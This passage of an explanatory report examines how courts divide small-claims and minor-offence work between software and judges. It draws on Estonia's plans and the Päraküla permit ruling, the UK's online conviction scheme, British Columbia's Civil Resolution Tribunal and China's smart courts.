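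In the second stage AI would manage the exchange of documents before trial in simpler cases, help analyse evidence, summarise long submissions and point out what the parties disagree about. It would also study legislation and case law and prepare what the English text calls a draft settlement, which the Blavatnik School takes to mean a draft decision. These drafts would mainly cover results that follow a formula, such as maintenance, default interest and price reductions. The judge would have to check that the draft complied with legislation and case law, and could correct it and develop the law further.

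This is sign-off, and its usefulness depends on what the judge checks. Software can calculate default interest once the court knows the sum and the date. But if the plumber's customer asks to pay less because the pipe still leaks, somebody has to decide how much less the faulty repair was worth before software can apply a formula, and that decision depends on her photographs and the plumber's reply. The plan's wording of the duty to check covers the law and earlier cases but does not mention the evidence. A conscientious judge would look at the photographs anyway, but a busy one might sign after confirming only that the formula was right.

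The plan also includes an application that would estimate people's chances of success, and the likely cost and time, before they went to court. Another part is an online platform where AI would suggest a settlement to the parties. Neither tool would give a ruling, but a discouraging estimate could lead someone to drop a good claim before a judge saw it.

Estonian courts had not yet done most of this in 2025 and 2026. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by Margit Lauri, an adviser on courts at the justice ministry, lists translation, transcription, anonymisation and an AI assistant as current uses, and puts initial drafts of judgments under "Next Step". Kõve told a conference in Tallinn that he hoped AI might help judges get an overview of very large cases, according to the Supreme Court of Estonia's *Arutelu* (2025). The same text adds that the courts want to upgrade their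 information system by 2030. ERR News reported in *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* that the justice minister has promised AI screening of loan applicants as part of a reform of payment orders.

Lower-court judges, who handle most small claims, may be the hardest to persuade of the value of digital tools. Cantero Gamito and Gentile describe a workshop in Tartu in March 2023 where Supreme Court judges were positive about these tools. Lower-court judges were less positive, and some said they worked more efficiently on paper because the existing system kept malfunctioning.

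The Blavatnik School found no reported case of an Estonian judge informally using AI to draft a judgment, and no binding Estonian rules that expressly govern AI in the courts. But the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no judge uses AI this way. Viljar Peep, who manages the judicial reform at the ministry, said in July 2025 that "nobody really knows" how legal professionals use freely available AI tools, while tools made specially for them were at a very early stage. In Oristano, the chatbot's part in the ruling came to light because the judge had left a piece of its reply in the text.

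## Deciding which cases and tasks go to the machine

Vos, Briggs and the Estonian courts would all start by giving the machine simple cases. But a court usually finds out whether a case is simple by working through it, and cases have to be sorted before then. The sorting can use only what is available at the start, such as the sum claimed, the type of claim and the boxes the parties tick. Most claims can be sorted correctly this way, but the ones sorted wrongly tend to be those in which a person would have made a difference.

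### The sum at stake

A court that wants to save judges' time has reason to start with the smallest claims, because an hour of a judge's time costs the same whether the claim is for 900 euros or 90,000. The amount claimed is also easy to check.

The sum claimed has little to do with how hard the claim is, though. A company may sue for 90,000 euros on an invoice that nobody disputes, while a claim for a 900-euro debt can depend on whether the lender was allowed to grant the loan at all. The sum also doesn't show everything that is at stake. If a company has put the same clause in its contracts with 10,000 customers and claims 900 euros from each of them, nine million euros depend on whether the clause is valid, yet each claim falls under the limit. The dispute over Briggs's kettle is a good candidate for a machine because the kettle is cheap and the outcome affects nobody else.

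### The number of similar cases

Software developers prefer common types of case, because the cost of development is spread over many cases and past rulings show the usual result. The UK government wanted the first offences in its automatic conviction scheme to be straightforward and numerous, with enough sentencing data to set a standard penalty, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024).

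A large number of cases may come from one claimant. If a parking company uses a faulty template, the fault recurs in every claim it files. A judge who reads fifty of the claims may notice the fault, but software that handles each one separately will miss it unless someone has told it to look.

Past rulings can also mislead about which cases are simple. Since 2015 England and Wales have had a single justice procedure for minor offences, in which one magistrate, with a legal adviser, decides on the papers. Gibbs (2025), in *Industrial-scale prosecution*, a critical report for the charity Transform Justice, found that 73 per cent of defendants enter no plea. For littering the figure is 94 per cent. The courts nearly always convict people who do not respond, so the outcomes are nearly uniform. That uniformity does not prove that littering cases are simple, because in most of them nobody put the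 defendant's side.

A similar mistake is to assume that disputes are simple because the procedure is simple. Veersalu (2023), in *Automation within a Novel Platform for the European Small Claims Procedure*, argues that the EU's cross-border procedure suits automation because it is already simplified and standardised. That is a good reason to automate its forms and translations, but two parties can fill in the same standard form about a faulty washing machine and still disagree about who broke it.

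### Clear rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "interest runs from the day after the due date", from standards, such as "the plumber must take reasonable care". The usual advice is to have the machine apply rules and the judge apply standards. This is sound for a rule-based system, because someone has to write its conditions in advance and nobody can list them all for "reasonable". The experiments with language models are less clear.

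In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fit precedent. The model's rulings depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy, whereas sympathy had influenced the human judges more than precedent had.

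This suggests that a model may be well suited to cases where judges should apply the law regardless of their feelings about a party, and badly suited to cases where they are expected to show some mercy. However, the evidence comes from one appeal on one legal question, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

A later test compared a rule with a standard directly. According to a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, apparently from a paper called *Silicon Formalism*, judges were more likely to follow the law under the rule than under the standard, although the difference was not statistically significant. GPT was equally consistent under both. If that is right, the usual advice may describe the weaknesses of judges better than those of language models. But scoring who "followed the law" required a standard with a correct answer in the case at hand, and small claims courts have trouble with standards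 on which two careful judges would differ.

Arbel (2025) tested models on open-ended legal questions by repeating three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced some surprising human patterns. For example, when judging whether someone was careless, they gave more weight to what other people usually do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution, as the human participants had.

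Matching the average person's judgment is useful when a legal test depends on what the average person would think, but it can be a serious defect elsewhere. Like the human participants, Arbel's models judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. Consumer law often protects buyers from such fees, so a court that relied on this judgment could order people to pay money they do not owe.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) examined the claim that models can settle what a word in a contract or statute means, and concluded that the models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers".

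All these experiments give the model the facts and ask it to apply the law, whereas in a dispute over a leaking pipe the court must first establish what happened. Good results on standards therefore support using models for legal questions within a case more than they support having them decide the whole case.

### Disputed facts

A better criterion is whether the parties disagree about what happened. If they do, somebody may have to decide whom to believe. A judge can ask questions, notice an evasive answer and order a party to produce a document. Software that reads two written statements is more likely to favor the better-written one, and anyone can now use a chatbot to write a polished account of events that never happened.

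A court learns of a disagreement only if someone expresses it, so it cannot tell whether a silent defendant agrees. Treating silence as a dispute would send nearly every case to a judge, since the great majority of judgments are default judgments. But treating it as agreement would classify as simple the case of every defendant whose letter was lost.

Even explicit disagreement does not help if the sorting takes no account of it. Irish Legal News' *England* describes a pensioner convicted under the single justice procedure over a car that was allegedly uninsured on 6 February 2026. She had written to the court that she understood the car to be fully insured from April 2025, but the case stayed on the fast track. After the Press Association drew attention to the case, the licensing agency offered to review her documents and to seek to overturn the conviction if a registration error had caused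 the problem. A human magistrate dealt with the case, so the fault lay in the sorting, where nobody had made a letter like hers a reason to take a case off the fast track.

Defendants can also exploit this criterion. If ticking "I dispute this" guarantees a wait of many months for a judge, some people who owe the money will tick it. A court could screen out hopeless defences, but whoever does the screening is already judging the case.

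### Discretion, and the forest permits

In a 2020 remark, Kõve limited full automation to matters in which the law leaves no discretion. Estonia's Supreme Court has since set a different limit. Ivo Pilving, a judge on the court, summarises its ruling in the Päraküla case in the slides *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*.

Estonia's Environmental Board used what it called an expert system to issue tens of thousands of forest-cutting permits a year, sometimes within seconds of an application. The disputed permits covered land in a "green network", an area that planners set aside to keep natural habitats connected. The local municipality had not set specific conditions for protecting the area, so the Board had broad discretion over what to require. The system's programmers had not included any of the green network's requirements.

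The court declared the permits unlawful. It held that a decision by an algorithm is an administrative act like any other, so the general principles of administrative procedure apply, and the system's data must be correct, current and lawful. Authorities may still automate standard discretionary decisions, but an official must decide complex or unusual cases.

In this case the missing conditions probably helped to hide the problem. A program that compares an application with a list of conditions would classify land with no conditions as the easiest case of all, but in law it was harder, because the official had to work out what protection the area needed. The same problem arises in small claims. If a contract does not mention what happens when the work is late, software has no term to apply, so a judge has to decide what would be reasonable.

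The court's test also leaves open how unusual cases will be recognised. A system can recognise them only by the features that its designers thought of. The Board could add green networks to the list, but the next unlawful permit would involve something else. The ruling concerns public authorities, not how courts handle civil claims, though the same gap would exist there.

### Consent, and conviction by clicking

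Consent makes the machine's ruling acceptable because both sides chose it, whereas the other criteria are meant to predict whether the machine will be right. The UK's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* combines consent with limits on the type of case, in a scheme for criminal offences that involves no judge.

An adult accused of a listed offence receives an electronic offer. By accepting it, the person pleads guilty and agrees to the conviction and the penalty. Acceptance is itself the conviction, and the person has 28 days to pay. The fine is fixed in advance for each offence, and only minor offences that do not carry imprisonment can be listed. If the person does nothing, there is no automatic conviction and the case takes another route, such as the single justice procedure. A payment order, by contrast, becomes binding if the recipient does nothing.

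The ministry promised that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", according to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*. This is fair about the fines, because ministers would set them and the software would only apply them. But the Act lets the prosecutor set the prosecution costs and, up to a maximum, any compensation. A train company that prosecutes a passenger would therefore set part of what the passenger has to pay for an offence against the company.

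The first three offences were to be travelling by train without a valid ticket, doing the same by tram, and fishing without a rod licence. Even offences that look this simple can raise legal disputes. Kent Law Society objected to including rail fares, and Gibbs describes a passenger, Sarah Hodgson, who argued in court that the train company had misread the law. The company's representative could not answer her, and the prosecution was withdrawn. A passenger who did not know they had this defence might well click "accept". Gibbs found that no free legal advice exists for people prosecuted under the single justice procedure, which covers the same offences, and that paying a lawyer is likely to cost more than pleading guilty.

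One safeguard is the short cooling-off period the ministry planned. Another is that a magistrates' court can set aside a conviction that appears unjust, on request or on its own initiative. A magistrate sitting alone can set a conviction aside, but only a fuller bench can refuse to, after the parties have had a chance to attend. The remedy is generous because the convicted person need not point to a legal error, but it helps only those who later realise they had a defence, unless the prosecutor or the court notices the problem.

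The power is in force, but it appears that nobody has yet used it. *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought it into effect on 7 November 2023, the date given in the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, into which Parliament inserted the power. Ministers still have to list the offences it covers before prosecutors can make the offer. The UK Parliament's record of the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* regulations shows that ministers laid a draft list in December 2023 and that the procedure in both Houses ended on 23 January 2024, but the official legislation website marks the 2024 regulations as a draft that has not become law.

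### Tasks within a case

A court can divide a case between software and a judge by splitting it into tasks: taking in the claim, summarising the file, calculating sums, drafting the ruling and deciding. In a difficult case, for example, software could calculate the interest while a judge decides who is right.

A useful test for each task is whether a person can check the result faster than they could do the work. Calculation passes easily, because the judge can enter the sum and the date into another calculator and compare the results. A summary does badly, because the judge would have to read all the emails to discover that it omits an important one. A draft ruling falls in between, because a judge can look up a statute far more quickly than they can check a finding of fact.

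Using a machine just to take in claims often carries a risk of shutting people out. Pilving's slides include the case of a Mr Tammer, who tried to renew his weapons permit through a police website. He was missing a psychiatrist's certificate because of long waiting times, and the website refused incomplete applications, so he applied late. The Supreme Court excused the delay because authorities must accept an incomplete application and set a deadline for completing it. The majority did not find the website's design itself unlawful, but a dissenting opinion argued that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. The website had made no decision about his permit, but its compulsory field had the same effect as a refusal while he lacked the certificate. An online small-claims form that required a written contract would similarly block a claim by someone who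 hired a plumber by phone.

### Three claims for 900 euros

Suppose a court lets software rule on any claim up to 2,000 euros unless the defendant disputes it. Three claims arrive, each for 900 euros.

A garage sues a car owner over an unpaid repair bill, and the owner admits the debt and asks to pay in instalments. A plumber sues for payment for a bathroom job, and the customer sends photographs of the leaking pipe. A lender sues for a loan of 500 euros plus 400 in interest and fees, and the borrower does not reply.

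The sorting rule first checks the sum, and all three claims pass. It then checks the defendant's answer, which sends the plumber's claim to a judge and the other two to the software. The lender's claim looks the most straightforward, with a signed contract, a fixed sum and no defence. But it may also be the one that most needs a judge, because 400 euros on a loan of 500 is a lot, and the borrower may not know that the law limits what lenders can charge.

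The court can improve the rule by adding a third check, which sends every consumer loan to a judge.

| Claim for 900 euros | Defendant's answer | Rule with two checks | Rule with the loan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | Admits it, asks for instalments | Software | Software, with a person to set the instalments |
| Plumber | Disputes the quality of the work | Judge | Judge |
| Lender | None | Software | Judge |

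The added check costs money because a judge now reads every loan claim, including the sound ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge costs 60 euros more per claim than the software, the software awards 300 euros too much whenever a loan is defective, a judge would always notice the defect, and four out of five borrowers never challenge the result. Each defective claim left to the software then costs the borrower 240 euros on average (four-fifths of 300).

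If one loan claim in five is defective, the average loss per claim is 48 euros, less than the 60 euros it costs to have a judge decide it. On these figures the court should leave the loans to the software. If a legislature decides that a euro wrongly taken from a borrower matters twice as much as a euro of court spending, the loss counts as 96 euros and the loans should go to a judge, even though the software is the same.

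In the same calculation, if the loans are one-third the size and the excess is 100 euros, the loss per defective claim falls to 80 euros. Without the double weighting, the court should then use software even if seven in ten claims were defective, since the average loss would be 56 euros per claim. A limit based only on the sum can produce this result without anyone noticing, though few people would accept it if someone explained it to them.

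Sending an easy claim to a judge also does harm. The garage would wait months for money that the owner admits owing, and everyone behind it in the queue would wait longer. Each unnecessary hour of a judge's time appears in the court's accounts, but if a case wrongly goes to the machine and a borrower pays 300 euros too much, the court learns of it only if he complains. A court that adjusts its routing rule according to its own data will therefore tend to conclude that too many cases are going to judges.

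### Who can move the line

The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, proposes which offences can lead to automatic conviction, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the list. Under the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, the offences must be minor and not punishable with prison. Within those limits, ministers can extend the list without a new Act.

The ministry planned from the beginning to add offences. In its response to the 2016 consultation, it said it intended to add some road offences if the first three went well, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MoJ to press ahead with online conviction plans*. The 2024 memorandum promises a review within two years "with a view to expanding the number of offences". It also forecasts that the scheme will lose £168,000 in income at first and save money as more offences are added. Because the review aims at expansion and the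 scheme saves money only if it grows, the review is unlikely to recommend shrinking it.

The single justice procedure has already grown this way. It covers at least 110 offences, many of which ministers added through secondary legislation after 2015. Its caseload more than doubled between 2016 and 2024, to 780,383 cases, about two-thirds of all cases in the magistrates' courts. Gibbs notes that the figures do not show how much of the growth comes from the longer list of offences and how much from organisations prosecuting more people.

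The line between the work of machines and judges can also move through pilot schemes, without any formal decision. Briggs recalls an electronic filing system that began in a few English courts in 2015 under hurriedly drafted temporary rules. The courts extended it to other places, and nobody corrected the errors in the rules for almost ten years. He blames the lack of agreed aims, since the groups that did discuss the aims met in private. It would be reasonable to move the line because the public's views had changed, but not because a pilot was convenient.

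A court could find some of the errors that would otherwise go unseen by sending a random one in fifty of the software's cases to a judge as well. For 10,000 claims, this would mean 200 reviews at 60 euros each, or 12,000 euros in total, and it would show how often the rule had misrouted a claim before anyone proposed widening it. The Ministry of Justice plans less thorough monitoring of automatic convictions. It intends to publish how many defendants receive the offer, how many accept, and how many change their minds during the cooling-off period. These figures would not show how many of the people who accepted had a defence.

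## British Columbia's online tribunal, where people still decide

The Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) in British Columbia, Canada, is in operation, unlike Estonia's robot judge, and closes several thousand small disputes a year. Some people mistake it for an AI court because nearly everyone uses it online. IRCAI's *Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT)* describes an online service that helps people settle disputes without a lawyer, which a tribunal can offer without AI. The entry appears in a catalogue kept by an AI research centre and draws on a Council of Europe collection about "Cyberjustice and AI".

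The Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) follows the guiding and sorting design. Software helps people describe their dispute and carries their messages and evidence, and a human tribunal member makes every ruling. The province pays for the tribunal, which began with condominium disputes in July 2016 and added claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars in June 2017, according to the tribunal's *About the CRT*. It now covers six areas, including road accidents and intimate images shared without consent. It is compulsory for most small claims, and JD Supra's *Accessing Justice From Your Smartphone* lists only a few exceptions, such as a judge's order that a case go to the Provincial Court, which hears larger civil claims.

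### From guided questions to a ruling

Suppose the plumber and his customer lived in Vancouver and the bill were for 900 dollars. The plumber would start with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous web tool. He would answer simple questions, and the tool would classify his problem, give him legal information that fits his answers, and offer templates for a letter to the customer. If that didn't settle the matter, it would give him the right application form. The tool appears to be rule-based, since people write the questions and the information, and the tribunal's vice chairs approve the content.

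The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 35,146 uses of the tool in the year to March 2025. Only 25 per cent led to a claim, which the tribunal takes as a sign that many people resolved their disputes themselves. Some surely did, but the tool is anonymous, so the tribunal cannot know what happened to the rest. They may have learned that they had no case, given up, or come back later and been counted twice.

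Staff check the sorting, and if they think a claim falls outside the tribunal's powers, the applicant can withdraw it for a refund or ask a tribunal member to decide. This is better than the police website that refused Mr Tammer's incomplete form, because an applicant who disagrees can get a person to rule on the classification.

The tribunal then usually mails the customer a notice of the claim. Under the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Standard Rules* (2026), a notice sent by ordinary mail normally counts as served 20 days after the tribunal issues it, and she then has 14 days to respond. If she never opens the letter, she can be in default 34 days after it was issued.

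If she does respond, the two can negotiate through an online portal. If they don't agree, a case manager on the tribunal's staff takes over. The case manager can read and approve messages before the other side sees them, talk to one party privately, and ask what the customer could afford to pay. The parties generally cannot disclose these settlement talks to the tribunal member, so an offer to pay half will not count against the customer later. If they reach an agreement, a tribunal member can turn it into an enforceable order.

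Otherwise they prepare for a ruling. The plumber has 14 days to submit his evidence and arguments, the customer has 14 days to answer, and the plumber has another 14 to reply. Arguments are limited to 20,000 characters per claim. A tribunal member usually decides from the written submissions, occasionally after a video hearing. The winning party can enforce the decision like a court order.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
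|---|---|---|
| Solution Explorer | Classifies the problem, supplies information and forms | Staff write the content and vice chairs approve it |
| Application and response | Takes in the forms | Staff screen claims, and a member decides disputed questions of jurisdiction |
| Negotiation | Carries messages between the parties | The parties try to agree |
| Facilitation | Carries messages and documents | A case manager helps the parties reach a settlement |
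| Decision | Stores the evidence and arguments | A tribunal member rules |

The tribunal also charges fees differently from a scheme in which the loser has to ask for a human. HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) gives $125 to file and another $100 if the case needs a ruling. Greater Vancouver Realtors' *Resolving strata disputes* gives the same filing fee for condominium cases filed online and $150 for those filed by mail. Responding online is free. The tribunal first asks the applicant to pay for the ruling, so the plumber would normally pay for a person to read the customer's defence. Under a machine ruling with a right of appeal, the customer might have to pay for that herself after losing.

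### Generative AI at the tribunal

Parties have brought language models into cases at the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT). Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, describes a fencing dispute, *Yang v. Gibbs*, in which one side used ChatGPT, without success, to present or analyse evidence. Since February 2026 the rules have barred parties from citing cases that do not exist and from submitting evidence fabricated by an AI tool. The CRT's *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?* warns that a member may order a party who breaks these rules to pay the other side's legal expenses and compensate them for wasted time.

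These rules bind the parties. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's summary, *New CRT Rules Effective February 1, 2026* (2026), mentions no limit on what members or staff may do with AI. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Practice Direction* states that its members do not use AI to write decisions or analyse evidence. The CRT does not appear to have made a similar promise, though two-thirds of Canadian courts and tribunals have no AI policy at all, according to Law360 Canada.

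It is therefore well documented that tribunal members make the decisions, but not whether any of them uses a chatbot to summarise a file or draft a paragraph. Members publish their final decisions with reasons, but the reasons would not necessarily reveal chatbot use, as the Oristano case showed.

### How the disputes end

In the year to March 2025 the tribunal received 8,806 applications, 13 per cent more than the year before, and closed 6,928 disputes.

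| Outcome, 2024/2025 | All disputes | Small claims |
|---|---|---|
| Settled or withdrawn | 3,740 (54%) | 2,196 (47%) |
| Final decision by a tribunal member | 1,598 (23%) | 1,081 (23%) |
| Default or breach of the rules | 1,097 (16%) | 1,044 (22%) |
| Tribunal refused to resolve | 286 (4%) | 249 (5%) |
| Tribunal refused to accept | 207 (3%) | 145 (3%) |

The first row combines people who got what they wanted with people who gave up, because many who reach an agreement withdraw the claim. It therefore doesn't show how many of the 54 per cent were happy with the result.

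A strike in autumn 2025 gives a rough idea of how much these settlements depend on staff. Many of the tribunal's employees stopped work from 22 September to 27 October, while the website kept taking claims. In October, only 33 small claims ended in settlement or withdrawal, compared with about 180 in an average month of the previous year (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2025). Tribunal members still issued 147 final decisions in small claims, more than the usual 90. Part of the fall may be due to an overlapping postal strike or to settlements that nobody had recorded yet, but its size suggests that the portal settles few disputes without case managers.

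The default decisions also complicate the claim that people decide. A tribunal member makes each one, but may assume that the absent customer is liable and, for a debt, may order the full amount claimed with interest. Because the member has little to weigh, using software for these decisions would change less than using it for final ones. In small claims, default and non-compliance decisions are nearly as common as final ones, though their share of all closed small claims has fallen from 39 per cent in 2018/2019 to 22 per cent.

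A customer who finds out about a default decision can ask the tribunal to cancel it. In 2024/2025, members ruled on 83 requests and approved 73, generally because the person had never received the notice. In the three years to March 2022, they approved fewer than half. After an approval, the case returns to the normal process, where the customer can give their side for the first time. This remedy suits the most likely mistake in a default decision, but 83 requests is few compared with 1,097 decisions. Some of the customers who did not ask no doubt owed the money, and some may not have known they could ask.

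Subtracting the annual report's totals from the running totals to March 2026 on the tribunal's website gives about 9,000 new applications and 7,600 closed disputes in 2025/2026. The tribunal made about 2,150 final decisions that year, a third more than the year before. These estimates assume that both sources count in the same way.

### Waiting for a person

The tribunal has slowed as its open caseload has grown. HiiL reported a median of 57 days to resolve a small claim in 2022. By 2024/2025 the median was 198 days, and the average for all disputes had risen from 150 days to 277 in two years. The number of open disputes rose from 1,972 in March 2022 to 8,044 in March 2025, and the running totals imply about 9,400 a year later.

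Cases that need a ruling take much longer. In *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do*, Shelley Lopez, who chairs the tribunal, puts the total at about two years for a typical small claim that does not settle. About six months of that is spent waiting for a tribunal member after both sides have submitted everything. Lopez blames the delays on a 66 per cent rise in new claims since 2022, which the tribunal's funding has not matched.

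Putting the procedure online saves people a trip to court, but it did not prevent this, because staff and members still do the work that grows with each new claim. Salaries and benefits made up $12.2 million of the $14.6 million the tribunal spent in 2024/2025, while fees brought in only $0.6 million. Each closed dispute cost $2,109 on average, though small claims generally cost less. The CRT's experience fits Briggs's argument that assistance alone will not handle a flood of claims, and is probably the best evidence for it, since the CRT automated the routine parts of the process from the start.

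It is weaker evidence for machine rulings, because much of the delay occurs before a case reaches a member, while staff screen claims and help people settle. Faster rulings would shorten the final six-month queue, but they would not shorten most of the two years unless the tribunal also skipped facilitation, where many of its disputes end.

### What the surveys can show

The tribunal surveys its users every month. In 2024/2025, 80 per cent of respondents felt it had treated them fairly and 75 per cent would recommend it, but only 51 per cent thought it had handled their dispute in good time, down from 67 per cent two years earlier.

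These percentages come from 487 replies to about 11,000 invitations, a response rate of 4 per cent. Applicants made up 71 per cent of those who answered and respondents 20 per cent, so the results mostly reflect people who brought a claim. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) had only 41 responses for June, and the tribunal reported 36 for July. Even if the 41 people were a random sample, a result of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. But they chose whether to reply, and nobody knows which way that skews the results.

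The tribunal sends survey invitations to people whose dispute has been withdrawn, has closed during case management, has ended by default, or is being prepared for a final decision. Most people who lose before a member are therefore asked before they know the result. The survey is reasonable evidence that users find the staff professional (93 per cent) and dislike the delays, but poor evidence of whether they accept the rulings.

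### The right to start again, 2017 to 2022

For its first five years of hearing small claims, the CRT in effect gave losing parties a right to a rehearing, which is far stronger than the right they have now. Anyone who disagreed with a final decision could file a notice of objection within 28 days of receiving it. The notice cancelled the decision, and the parties could start over in the Provincial Court. Unlike an objection to a payment order, this notice came after a person had ruled on the evidence.

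The province then amended the Civil Resolution Tribunal Act to remove the objection procedure (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2022). Only people whose decision was dated 30 June 2022 or earlier could still object. Parties to condominium disputes had also lost their right to appeal to a court. The tribunal's figures on court challenges include appeals in cases filed before 2019, but parties to newer cases can only seek judicial review.

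There were reasons to end the right to object. A decision was provisional until the time for objecting ran out. Mondaq's *Changes To The British Columbia Small Claims Act* had described the tribunal's decisions as enforceable "subject to the filing of a notice of objection". A losing company could undo months of work with one notice and make the winner prove the case again, and a winner with 900 dollars at stake might well have given up at that point.

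Supporters of machine rulings offer one main safeguard, a quick first decision followed by a full hearing before a judge on request. British Columbia had this arrangement but removed the right to a full hearing while the tribunal was still compulsory. The loss was easier to accept because a person made the first decision. A legislature that introduced machine rulings with a generous right to a human decision could later narrow that right in the same way, once the courts relied on the savings.

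### What judicial review offers instead

To challenge a decision, a party must now apply to the B.C. Supreme Court, the province's main trial court despite its name. The deadline is 60 days from the decision, with late applications allowed only in limited circumstances, according to the law firm Pushor Mitchell. Where the law treats the tribunal as having special expertise or gives it exclusive powers, the court overturns findings of fact or law only if they are patently unreasonable, meaning roughly that no sensible tribunal could have reached them. On other matters, the court checks whether the decision was correct. It also checks whether the procedure was fair.

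The deadline is longer than the old 28 days, but the proceeding is far more demanding. The tribunal is meant to be usable without a lawyer, and people need its permission to have one represent them in small claims. In the Supreme Court many people would want a lawyer, and the legal fees could easily exceed a claim capped at $5,000.

*Amimer v. Mills* (2024) shows what has changed for someone in the plumber's position. A contractor claimed that a homeowner still owed him money for a ceiling repair, and the homeowner replied that the work was bad. Both produced expert reports, but the homeowner had not let the contractor's expert into the house. The tribunal member preferred the homeowner's report and ordered the contractor to pay back $3,000. On judicial review, the court dismissed the contractor's challenge. It held that the tribunal could have ordered an inspection but had no duty to, because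 he had never asked for one. Before July 2022, he could have had a new hearing in the Provincial Court and asked for the inspection there.

The court was more demanding in a condominium case. An owner said that the president of the building's council had approved some alterations, and the council denied it. The tribunal member decided the case on written material alone. The court set the decision aside because, when parties have no lawyers, the tribunal must consider whether it needs an oral hearing even if nobody requests one. The dispute depended on whom to believe, and a written online procedure handles that kind of question least well.

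### How many people use it

Participants filed 33 applications for judicial review in 2024/2025, including 18 about small claims, or roughly one for every 60 final small claims decisions. Up to March 2022, while losing parties could still object, they filed nine applications for judicial review of small claims decisions, compared with 3,981 final decisions. In the next three years they filed 47, compared with 2,930 final decisions. Some people who would once have objected now seem to go to the Supreme Court instead, but the annual report omits the number of old notices of objection, so readers can't use it to work out how many others have given up.

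The tribunal does not publish how often court challenges to its decisions succeed. Its annual report summarises four court rulings from the year. Two upheld the tribunal and two did not, including one in which the Court of Appeal decided that an inflatable hot tub is not patio furniture, two years after a tribunal member had ruled that it was. These four cases don't show the overall success rate, because the tribunal selected them, three concerned condominiums, and parties may abandon or settle other challenges before a judge rules. The low number of challenges doesn't show that the unchallenged decisions were right either, because it depends on what a challenge costs as well as on how many people have grounds for one. The tribunal does not collect the figures needed to separate these two factors.

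Counting cases can also understate how much the courts correct, because one ruling can settle the law for thousands of people who never went to court. In October 2025 the B.C. Supreme Court found that claims for flight delays and cancellations belonged before a federal agency, which affected every such claim at the CRT. The Court of Appeal has since ruled that passengers can bring contractual claims for standard flight compensation at the CRT and can assign them to third parties (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). But such rulings help only with questions of law that many cases share. They would not help the contractor, who complained that the tribunal member had believed the wrong expert.

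## China's smart courts

At the Civil Resolution Tribunal, software carries messages and sorts claims, and a person makes the ruling. Software plays a much larger part in rulings in Chinese courts, where it drafts judgments and compares a judge's intended decision with other judges' past decisions. Officials have promoted this since the 2010s under the name "smart courts", which covers at least four different things. Officially a judge decides in all four, so China is an example of human sign-off on a large scale rather than of machine rulings with an appeal to a human.

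### Four systems under one name

The internet courts are probably the best known of China's smart courts abroad. Hangzhou opened the first in 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed. They handle a limited range of e-commerce disputes online, from filing to enforcement, with the judge and the parties connecting remotely, according to The China Story's *Smart Courts*. The judge still decides the case. In 2019 the Hangzhou court added an AI voice assistant for notices and telephone calls, according to the city's report *Hangzhou Internet Court unveils AI voice assistant* (2019).

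A second group of systems searches past judgments. One function shows the judge rulings in similar cases, and another warns when a draft departs too far from them. Both serve the policy of "similar judgments for similar cases", which China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) describes as a way of supervising trials. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) cites a 2023 report that over 97 per cent of Chinese courts used the search function.

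Courts also use software to draft rulings in high-volume disputes, such as banks' claims for unpaid loans, notably in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou. Loan claims suit this because a bank reuses the same contract and its own records supply the dates and sums. In April 2024 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, began testing an AI system in six provinces and cities to scale up one that Zhejiang had developed, according to Xinhua's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*.

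*AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (Leng, 2025), a state newspaper article, describes a civil case in Hangzhou. The judge reads the software's analysis of the file, holds an online hearing and reaches a verdict after 20 minutes. A language model drafts the judgment, and the judge reviews and signs it. The passage names neither the judge nor the parties, so it may be an illustration rather than a record of one case.

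The newest systems are general assistants built on language models, which can write the reasons for a judgment as well as fill in its standard parts. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced one in June 2024, and the Supreme People's Court launched its own model, Faxin, that November. According to Sprick, Faxin's training data include a database of almost 160 million judgments and an internal service that answers court staff's legal questions. This group overlaps with the others, since Shenzhen's assistant also looks up similar cases.

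### What the rules require

The main rules are in the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a nationwide policy in force since 8 December 2022. AI may assist judges, but however far the technology advances, it "should never replace a judge in making a judicial decision" (Sprick's translation). Judges remain responsible for the result. The Opinions also require judicial AI to follow the Socialist Core Values, the Communist Party's official list of public values.

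In the Chinese text of the same document, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*, the court also planned to expand judicial AI, aiming for a largely complete system by 2025 and high-level support at every stage of a case by 2030.

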